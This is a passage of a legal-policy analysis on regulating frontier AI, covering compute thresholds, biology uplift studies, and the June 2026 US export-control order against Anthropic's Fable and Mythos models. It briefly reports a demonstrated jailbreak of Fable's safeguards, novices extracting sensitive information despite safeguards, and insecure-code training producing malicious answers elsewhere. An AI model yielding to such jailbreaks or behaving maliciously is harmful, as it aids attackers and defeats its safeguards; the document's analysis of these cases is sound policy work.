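The number of models in the forecast may differ from the number a law covers, because some developers may never offer their models in the EU or the United States. But the trend is clear, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, found a similar one. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528.

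Kumar and Manning expect that a relative threshold, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The AI Act combines a definition of high-impact capabilities that moves with the frontier and a fixed presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations have those capabilities. As the frontier advances, the presumption will cover more and more models that do not meet the definition.

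Compute is also harder for outsiders to measure than supporters of thresholds suggest. A list by Epoch AI, apparently from mid-2025, contains 33 models that probably exceed 10^25 operations, but the group could not rule out that another 22 do too. When developers publish too little information, Epoch estimates compute from test scores, and in trials this method was wrong by an average factor of 2.2. Developers know their own totals, so this uncertainty makes enforcement harder but doesn't hinder companies that want to obey the law.

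#### Smaller models catching up

Dangerous abilities may also spread to models below the threshold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download have soon matched expensive proprietary ones, often within a year. It also describes a mathematical model in which developers with constant training budgets eventually score almost as well as developers whose budgets grow exponentially. That result applies to measures with an upper limit, such as the share of correct answers on a test, because a leader near 100 per cent has little room to improve while others catch up. The gap could persist for abilities without such a limit.

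Developers can also copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can keep a capable model below the threshold, and that more efficient training methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If, hypothetically, the required compute fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, well below the EU's threshold.

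Compute thresholds therefore protect the public only while models below them remain harmless, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out. If those models become dangerous, legislators face the situation the German judges described, in which unlisted dog breeds bite as often as listed ones. They could lower the threshold, but would then have to supervise more models, many of them harmless. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers compute useful for initial screening at the training stage, but not for controlling what happens afterwards.

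### Whether tests predict help to an attacker

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures something closer to the danger. Its value as evidence depends on whether a high score means that a person could do more harm with the model's help, which researchers call uplift. Two 2026 studies of novices reached very different conclusions on this question.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several leading AI models, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the eight problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little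 difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

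Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

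The results are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same gap across other evaluations. AI helps people a great deal with information, but it appears to help little with the whole chain of steps to a weapon, and that estimate is highly uncertain.

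Neither study establishes how dangerous today's models are. Both used models from 2025, and only nine people finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so it could have missed a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so someone more skilled at using AI could have got more out of the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that uplift differs between lone attackers, organised groups and laboratory insiders, and warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study.

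Developers' own trials are often much smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples and missing control conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent small trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, helps novices plan a biological weapon more than an existing model, Kimi K3, does. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant was an extreme outlier. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because one that small could easily miss a real effect. The developer did treat the trial as only one piece of evidence.

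*BioTIER* (2026) describes better trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so they cannot replace quicker tests of the model itself. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to produce significant results. By the time a large trial ends, developers have usually released newer models.

The computer-based results would probably satisfy the *Pfizer* test. But a developer facing a long ban could cite the laboratory trial, and the regulator would have to explain why it expects the current model to do more.

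### Safeguards without a finding of danger

Some developers have taken precautions before tests gave a clear result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to prevent theft of its weights. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could no longer rule it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, the decision rested partly on trials in which the model noticeably helped novices with acquiring biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

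Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that an inability to rule out danger did not justify the search for terrorist sleepers, but it let parliament impose duties on growers of genetically modified crops without proof of danger. Requiring a safeguard on an AI model resembles those duties, so an inability to rule out the danger could be enough to justify it, provided that the law relies on real test results and the burden is moderate.

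The companies' decisions also affect the necessity step of the proportionality test. They suggest that developers can release a powerful model with additional safeguards, which makes it harder for a government to argue that only a ban will work. But they don't prove that the safeguards work as well as a ban, or that the models were dangerous. A company may add safeguards to avoid bad publicity, and a court that treated its caution as an admission of danger would discourage other companies from being careful.

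### How many alarms are false

Even a good test produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose a law covers 1,000 models, of which 50 could materially help an attacker. A test that identifies 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the actual rates for AI models.

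| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged models, 45 are dangerous. That share is (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32, or about 32 per cent, so about two-thirds of the developers whose models are flagged would have a harmless model. A clearance is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 cleared models, or about 0.6 per cent, are dangerous.

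The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 per cent of the covered models were dangerous, the share of flagged models that are dangerous would fall to about 8 per cent. If 20 per cent were, it would rise to 69 per cent. The best argument for combining the two triggers is that a compute threshold excludes thousands of weak models and so makes an alarm more likely to be correct, even if the threshold is a poor guide to the danger of any single model.

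A second test can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it would flag about 50 of the 140 models, and 81 per cent of those would be dangerous. But the two tests together would miss between nine and ten of the 50 dangerous models, compared with five for the first test alone. Their mistakes will also rarely be fully independent. For example, if both rely on written answers, both may flag a model that explains laboratory work well but would be little help to someone doing it.

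Whether 32 per cent is enough depends on what an alarm leads to. It is easily enough to justify further testing, since German law allows officials to investigate a suspected danger before they can prove one. It would also strongly support temporary safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted users while the tests continue. Each of the men whose records matched the sleeper profile was far less likely than that to be a terrorist, and a company whose product triggers an alarm bears a lighter burden than a person under suspicion.

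A permanent ban on the flagged model would be much harder to defend on this evidence alone. The 32 per cent is also not the probability of an attack, which requires someone to misuse the model and succeed. Courts accept a lower probability when the possible harm is catastrophic, so a ban may still be defensible. But a regulator would first have to show why more testing or safeguards would not protect the public equally well.

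Proportionality applies to the testing too. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article in *Science*, notes that EU law requires regulators to match their demands to their aims. They need evaluations that provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers. Requiring an eight-week laboratory trial for all 1,000 models would probably be disproportionate. Requiring quick tests for every covered model, and the full trial only for the 140 they flag, would be much easier to justify.

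## Who decides, on what evidence and with what review

Any threshold will restrict some harmless models, but a regulator who acts before anyone has come to harm often has no better way to forecast harm. Courts that let the state act this early therefore look closely at who approves the measure, what reasons they give and who can correct a mistake. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two AI models because of what people might do with them, through a procedure with very few of these checks.

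### Safeguards at every stage

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American and British agencies intercepted communications in bulk. The agencies copied huge amounts of internet traffic and then searched it for terms such as an email address. Campaign groups and journalists challenged the British system at the European Court of Human Rights, where seventeen judges decided *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* in May 2021.

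According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), states have wide discretion to decide whether they need bulk interception, but those that use it must provide "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive must authorise each operation at the outset, when officials define its object and scope. Officials must assess at every stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate. Someone must supervise the operation while it runs, and an independent body must be able to review it afterwards. The barrister Milford (2021) writes that states have less discretion in designing these safeguards than in choosing the type of interception.

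The judges unanimously found the British system inadequate. A government minister had authorised the interception. Applications for warrants did not list the categories of search terms, so they did not show what kinds of communication analysts would examine. Analysts needed no prior internal approval to search for a particular person. A commissioner oversaw the agencies and a tribunal heard complaints from the public. The judges valued both but held that they could not make up for the missing checks at the start.

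The court was strict because bulk interception carries an inherent risk of abuse and has to be secret. Another reason for strictness applies to preventive measures generally, even public ones. When no harm follows a restriction, officials can credit the restriction and critics can say there was never any danger. Often neither side can prove its case, because there is no event for a court to investigate. An independent check is therefore most useful when officials make their forecast.

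American judges have also accepted preventive restrictions when procedural safeguards accompany them. In *Salerno*, the Supreme Court accepted detention before trial partly because the accused had a hearing, a lawyer and an immediate appeal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, it held that a censor who wants to stop a film must promptly go to court and prove the case there. The Court of Justice of the European Union is less willing to treat safeguards as sufficient. It forbids governments to require the storage of everyone's communications traffic data to fight crime, even under strict rules on access.

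Voorhoof (2021) reports that several Strasbourg judges in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* wrote separate opinions calling for stricter safeguards, including at the first stage of mass surveillance. Their concern is reasonable, since an approval procedure protects nobody if the approving body never refuses a request.

### A checklist for preventive orders

*Big Brother Watch* has no legal force in the United States, and it concerns people who do not know that the state is reading their messages. A company that receives an order knows about it and can sue. Governments also withdraw unsafe products without asking a judge first, as the EU did with virginiamycin. For an urgent order against an AI model, it may therefore be enough if an independent body confirms the order soon after it takes effect. With that adjustment, the court's safeguards turn into five questions:

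1. Did someone independent of the officials who wanted the order approve it, either beforehand or promptly afterwards?
2. Did the officials state the legal basis, the danger and the evidence precisely enough for someone else to check them?
3. Did they limit the order to what was necessary, and reconsider it as the facts changed?
4. Did an independent body supervise the order while it was in force?
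5. Could the people it affected obtain an independent review and a remedy?

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The government was concerned about their ability to find software flaws, which helps people repair systems as well as break into them. Fable was open to the public and, according to the company, had stronger safeguards than Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had first released Mythos in April only to selected organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

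The company was already fighting the government in court. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American firm.

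At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

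Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off that night for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them. The EU had been offered access to Mythos after weeks of talks and lost it within days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* cites the research firm Gartner's view that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

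Members of Congress sent the Commerce Department questions about the order on 18 June. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. Legion had built its product on Fable. It is an American company, but it employs developers in Canada.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. The new letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), released Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had by then evaluated "diversion risks", and Lutnick had found the safeguards adequate for these users. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*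 reports that he kept the right to change the restrictions again if circumstances changed.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

### Two accounts of the evidence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting its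 consumer product before safety. On his account, the government turned to export controls reluctantly and as a last resort.

The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. This makes the warning more credible, because an investor has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in a company it partly owns. Officials may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

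Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company says it reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It adds that before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that unlocked its hacking abilities in general.

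Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It relied on making successful attacks narrow or resource-intensive, and on monitoring users so that it could stop attacks quickly. It argued that developers could hardly release any new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

Both sides accept that somebody got past one of Fable's safeguards, and neither has pointed to an attack that followed. They disagree about how much the jailbreak made possible and whether it added anything to what attackers could already do. Anthropic's statement does not mention the request that Sacks says the company refused.

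Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with GPT-5.5. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, shutting Fable down removed very little danger. But the demonstration shows only the minimum that the jailbreak could unlock. Fable was more powerful than its predecessors, and a skilled attacker might have got more out of it than the testers did. The government may have had evidence of this, as it had classified evidence in the TikTok case, but it gave Anthropic none in writing, so the company could not respond to it.

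Judges in that case deferred to a decision that Congress had made after years of negotiation and on a substantial public record. Such deference would be harder to justify here, because Lutnick's letter contained no findings to which a court could defer.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations made under it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these rules, mostly by listing sensitive goods, software and technology that companies may not send to certain destinations without a licence.

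The bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for something no published rule covers. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires, and the government usually keeps it confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the bureau has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. However, no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

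Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds some factual basis for that risk in the models' reported hacking abilities. But it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the requirement also covers people with no apparent link to those services, such as a Canadian software developer.

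Both provisions require an export, and whether one occurred is the hardest legal question in the case. In the ordinary sense, an export occurs when something leaves the country. Anthropic's model weights stayed on its servers, and a customer abroad sent a question and received an answer. Reddie describes what crossed the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights probably falls under this rule. A customer who only types questions never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

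The bureau's earlier statements favour the customer. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software on somebody else's server is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a rule the bureau issued in 2016, a company does not release technology merely by giving someone potential access to it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests the representatives thought existing law did not cover remote access, although legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has.

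#### Arguments for a wider reading

The department could reply that access is enough for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it receives. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough, citing a similar case in the regulations. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

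Rozenshtein suggests that the regulations could instead apply to a model's answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some answers might qualify, for example if they helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. The user clearly receives the answer, so this argument does not depend on whether the company has released the model. But Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or tools. A ban on all foreign use would then have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which is the fact in dispute.

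The Treasury already uses sanctions law to ban certain cloud services for Russia, so that law might have offered a firmer basis for restricting a service. But it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The government could probably require a licence before foreign engineers handled the weights, but that part of the order would not have cut off any customers. To cut them off, the government had to read "export" in a way the bureau had rejected for years.

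### Whether the order was justified

Even if the legal basis was weak, the government's supporters can point out that it had no better tool. Congress had not given any agency the power to stop a dangerous model, and ordinary rulemaking takes months. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, a public consultation would also have advertised it to attackers. *Just Security* expects such one-off private orders to continue unless the government considers broader rules on AI safety. Commerce reopened access in stages, and the episode lasted less than three weeks.

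Some of the order's critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress, which opposes Trump's approach, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The R Street Institute argues that the order could not have achieved its aim because foreigners can disguise their location and nothing stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to someone abroad. The shutdown also deprived defenders of a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do. A cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings called the order an "own goal" for national defence.

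It also objects that the government did not restrict other models even though the same technique worked on them. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. These facts are consistent with retaliation but do not prove it. Two weeks later the government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that the government only wanted to punish Anthropic.

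In principle, the department could have issued a milder order, requiring Anthropic to restrict Fable's work on software security until the company had fixed the weakness. Hundreds of millions of people could then have kept using Fable for everything else. If Sacks is right that the company had already refused to act, officials had some reason to doubt voluntary measures, but a binding order would not have depended on the company's goodwill.

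Under the checklist, the order looks like this.

| Question | The order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent approval | None disclosed; the Commerce Secretary issued the order |
| Stated grounds | Legal provisions cited, but no description of the danger or the evidence |
| Necessity and reconsideration | All foreign nationals, all uses, "until further notice"; eased after 14 days and lifted after 18 |
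| Supervision | None disclosed; members of Congress sent questions |
| Later review | One customer sued; Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review |

Urgency can explain why nobody independent approved the order on a Friday evening, but not why nobody did so in the following two weeks or why Anthropic received no written account of the danger. Officials already had a demonstration and could have described it to the company in confidence. This was the easiest safeguard to provide and would have helped the most, because the company could then have corrected a mistake or repaired the flaw.

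The order does best on reconsideration, since the department reassessed the risks and narrowed the restriction. But it did so in private negotiations, and a company that has lost its main products has little bargaining power.

Courts provide only limited review after an order is issued. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which Americans challenge federal agencies. Someone affected can still claim that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but courts rarely accept such claims. Legion argued that the order went beyond the statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and federal courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, so an order can have most of its effect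 before any judge examines it.

### Licensing without a licence

On the day of the partial easing, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to industry, published *What Should Be Done* (2026). The paper says its author had predicted that Trump's voluntary testing programme would in practice become compulsory preapproval, and it counts the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Conner reached the same conclusion for the Center for American Progress in August, reasoning that a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's models will hardly treat the next request as optional.

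A developer is formally free to refuse a request. But if it complies, it has less protection than a company that is refused a licence, because there is no decision to appeal. For example, nobody ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so a court would have had no order to overturn.

Conner also points out that secrecy could let officials give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving a rival's. He has no evidence that this has happened. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

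Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) because the government had still not published its framework. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the records in August and sued on 1 September. By Allen's description, the framework applies to models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, it leaves out models that anyone can download, which nobody can recall after release.

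The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus found almost nothing in them (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages.

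According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld the document under three freedom of information exemptions, which cover classified material, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government.

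Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. But this does not explain why the framework's legal authority or scope must also stay secret. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

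## Four kinds of threshold rule under the courts' tests

A fair procedure can correct a mistaken order, but it leaves open how much the law may demand of developers. No constitutional court has yet reviewed a capability-threshold rule for frontier AI, so any forecast of how one would rule must rely on rulings about other preventive measures. The outcome depends heavily on which of those measures the court considers comparable.

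### Surveillance or hazardous technology

The technology cases are a closer match for capability-threshold rules than the surveillance cases. In the surveillance cases, the state looked into the private lives of many people, often secretly, and most of them had done nothing to prompt it. A capability-threshold rule openly burdens a few companies that chose to build the product, and they can lobby against the rule, challenge it in court and pass some of its cost on to customers. Growers of modified crops were in much the same position when the Federal Constitutional Court upheld their duties without proof that the crops were dangerous. The technology cases let a legislature restrict a product while scientists are still unsure how dangerous it is, although in EU law mere conjecture is not enough.

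The comparison with maize is imperfect, partly because growing maize is not a form of expression. A developer can argue that publishing a model is speech, and a university can argue that training one is research. German law permits limits on research only to protect other constitutional interests, and an American court may have to decide whether the First Amendment applies before it considers the danger.

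Restricting an AI model can also burden users more than restricting a crop does. Shoppers hardly notice if farmers switch to another kind of maize, but when Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, its customers lost a tool that some had built their products on. The burden on users is much smaller if the state acts before release, when nobody relies on the model yet.

The surveillance cases may also apply to how a threshold is enforced, so a court could uphold a threshold but strike down the monitoring that enforces it. To check a limit on training compute, inspectors could read a developer's records, as they would in a factory. They could also make cloud companies report customers who rent enough chips for a large training run, which would cover few people and reveal little about their private lives. A duty to store every user's conversations and scan them for questions about pathogens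 would be far more intrusive. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the general storage of traffic data to fight crime, and conversations reveal much more than traffic data.

### The disclosure duty

Suppose a developer that sells in both Europe and the United States has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York. Novices who use it answer four times as many hard biology questions correctly as novices with only the internet. Nobody has run a laboratory trial or misused the model, and the police know of no suspect. The developer wants to sell online access now and publish the weights in three months. Any court would accept the prevention of mass deaths as a legitimate purpose, so the outcome depends on the remaining steps of the courts' tests.

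Making the developer publish its test results and safety plans is suitable because customers, researchers and regulators can then react. At the necessity step, the developer would propose a confidential report to a regulator, which would protect its trade secrets and avoid telling attackers which model to try. That would warn the regulator equally well, but the public could not check what the developer or the regulator did. A court would probably accept a public summary that leaves out the hazardous details. The rule is almost certain to survive in Europe, since the burden is light and the German court upheld a public register of genetically modified crops even though activists could use it to find fields to destroy.

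American courts would treat a public disclosure rule as compelled speech. They are lenient when the law requires a business to state plain facts about what it sells. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients paid no fee to add that they might still owe court costs. But in 2018 it sided with anti-abortion pregnancy centres that did not want to post a notice about state-funded abortions. Test scores and incident reports look more like the facts the lawyer had to disclose than a forecast of catastrophe does. A court might again suggest a confidential report as the milder alternative, and would have to give that option more weight under strict scrutiny. The factual part of the rule will probably survive, although a broad ruling for xAI in its appeal over California's training-data law could change that.

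### The testing duty

Testing the model is suitable even though the tests are imperfect. The obvious milder alternative is to start with quick tests and require a laboratory trial only if the results are concerning, as this model's would be. The developer must also reduce any danger it finds, but it is harder to say by how much.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes borrowing a principle from safety regulation for the uses that the Act calls "high-risk", such as grading exams or running power grids. The principle is that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer would have to keep adding safeguards until the burden of the next one grossly outweighed its benefit, and should not deploy the system if the remaining risk was still unacceptable.

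Other articles of the Act govern frontier models, but a court could apply the same principle. Suppose, using invented figures, that one filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests and barely affects anyone else, while a second stops another 1 per cent but also blocks half of all legitimate biology questions. The law could require the first filter but hardly the second. Real cases will be less clear, because nobody can say exactly how much a filter reduces the risk of a rare catastrophe.

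The rule is very likely to survive in Europe, since the German court upheld heavier duties on the growers of modified crops.

In the United States, a duty to run tests and protect a model's weights mostly regulates conduct. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that a duty to make the model refuse certain questions is more open to constitutional challenge. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The institute calls the paper a starting point because the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

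Mark and Scher expect that a court might treat mandatory safety tests as a restriction on content, since the tests mostly examine text. Training a model to avoid one kind of answer can change others. For example, researchers found that training models to write insecure code led them to give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. A developer could argue that the state was indirectly changing its model's answers about politics.

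Mark and Scher still think such a rule could pass strict scrutiny if it covers only the gravest risks. They suggest copying the categories that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their safety policies. This would help show that developers can bear the burden, but it would be weaker evidence that the categories match the danger, because the companies chose them and can revise them.

Lawmakers can better reduce the legal risk by requiring a result and letting the developer decide how to achieve it. Our developer could then answer biology questions fully, but only for vetted users. With this milder design, a rule on biological weapons would probably survive a court challenge in the United States too. A rule against "harmful manipulation" would be much more vulnerable, because it would be hard to enforce without judging which arguments a model may make.

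### The release permit

Europeans are used to permits for drugs, reactors and modified crops, and a court would readily find a permit requirement suitable. A waiting period is milder: the developer announces a release 60 days ahead and may proceed unless the authority objects. If the authority can finish its tests in that time, a waiting period protects the public equally well. To require a permit instead, the legislature would have to explain why a release should remain illegal merely because officials have not replied.

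The case for requiring a permit is good for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them after publication. It is weaker for online access, because the developer can add safeguards later or switch the model off. The law would therefore be easier to defend if it required a permit only for publishing weights and set a waiting period for selling access. It would also need clear criteria, a deadline and court review.

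Even under a valid law, officials would have to justify refusing a permit for this particular model. The biology results show that it helps people answer questions, but not that it helps them complete the laboratory work. These results could support postponing the release of the weights until a laboratory trial is finished, but they would hardly justify permanently refusing to let the developer sell access with safeguards. European courts would probably uphold a permit law with these features, but they would often overturn individual refusals.

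American law is less favourable. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing scheme even if the First Amendment protects AI models, provided that it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that the government has to justify each refusal. They add that a content-neutral scheme needs none of these safeguards, but the 2002 case they cite, about permits for events in Chicago's parks, doesn't go that far. The Supreme Court dropped some of the procedural requirements but still demanded adequate standards and effective judicial review, so a secret framework would fail even this looser test.

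Mark and Scher have stronger evidence that judges accept limits on software. An appeals court let the government require registration from sellers of a program that told customers when to trade, and another judge upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. In both cases the government was regulating what the software did. Mark and Scher also believe the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. A permit requirement for publishing weights is therefore legally safer than one for publishing training code.

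Comparing the release of a dangerous model to training a terrorist group, which the Supreme Court let Congress ban in *Holder*, is less convincing because the developer would be publishing the weights for everyone. The TikTok ruling is more helpful, although in that case Congress could name the adversary.

#### Speed and clarity

Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher concluded that no existing agency could restrict frontier models in general. The Commerce Department tried to restrict two models with export controls in June 2026, but lifted the order before any court could test that conclusion.

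Even with a clear statute, an agency needs time to write its rules, and developers may release several new models before it finishes. The White House may take 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, or 360 if a complex rule needs 180 days of comment, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments.

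Congress can shorten the process. Courts have also let agencies skip public comment for good cause, for example in rules issued after September 2001 that took certificates away from pilots considered security risks. But an agency that can change its criteria quickly may struggle to keep them clear enough for the First Amendment. Congress could address this by defining the forbidden result, such as material help to a novice making a pathogen, and letting the agency update only the tests.

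With such a statute, a permit requirement for publishing weights has a somewhat better than even chance of surviving in the United States. A general permit requirement for offering a chatbot has a worse chance, because a court would be more likely to see the chatbot's answers as speech. An American court, like a European one, would probably ask why a waiting period is not enough.

### Secret research

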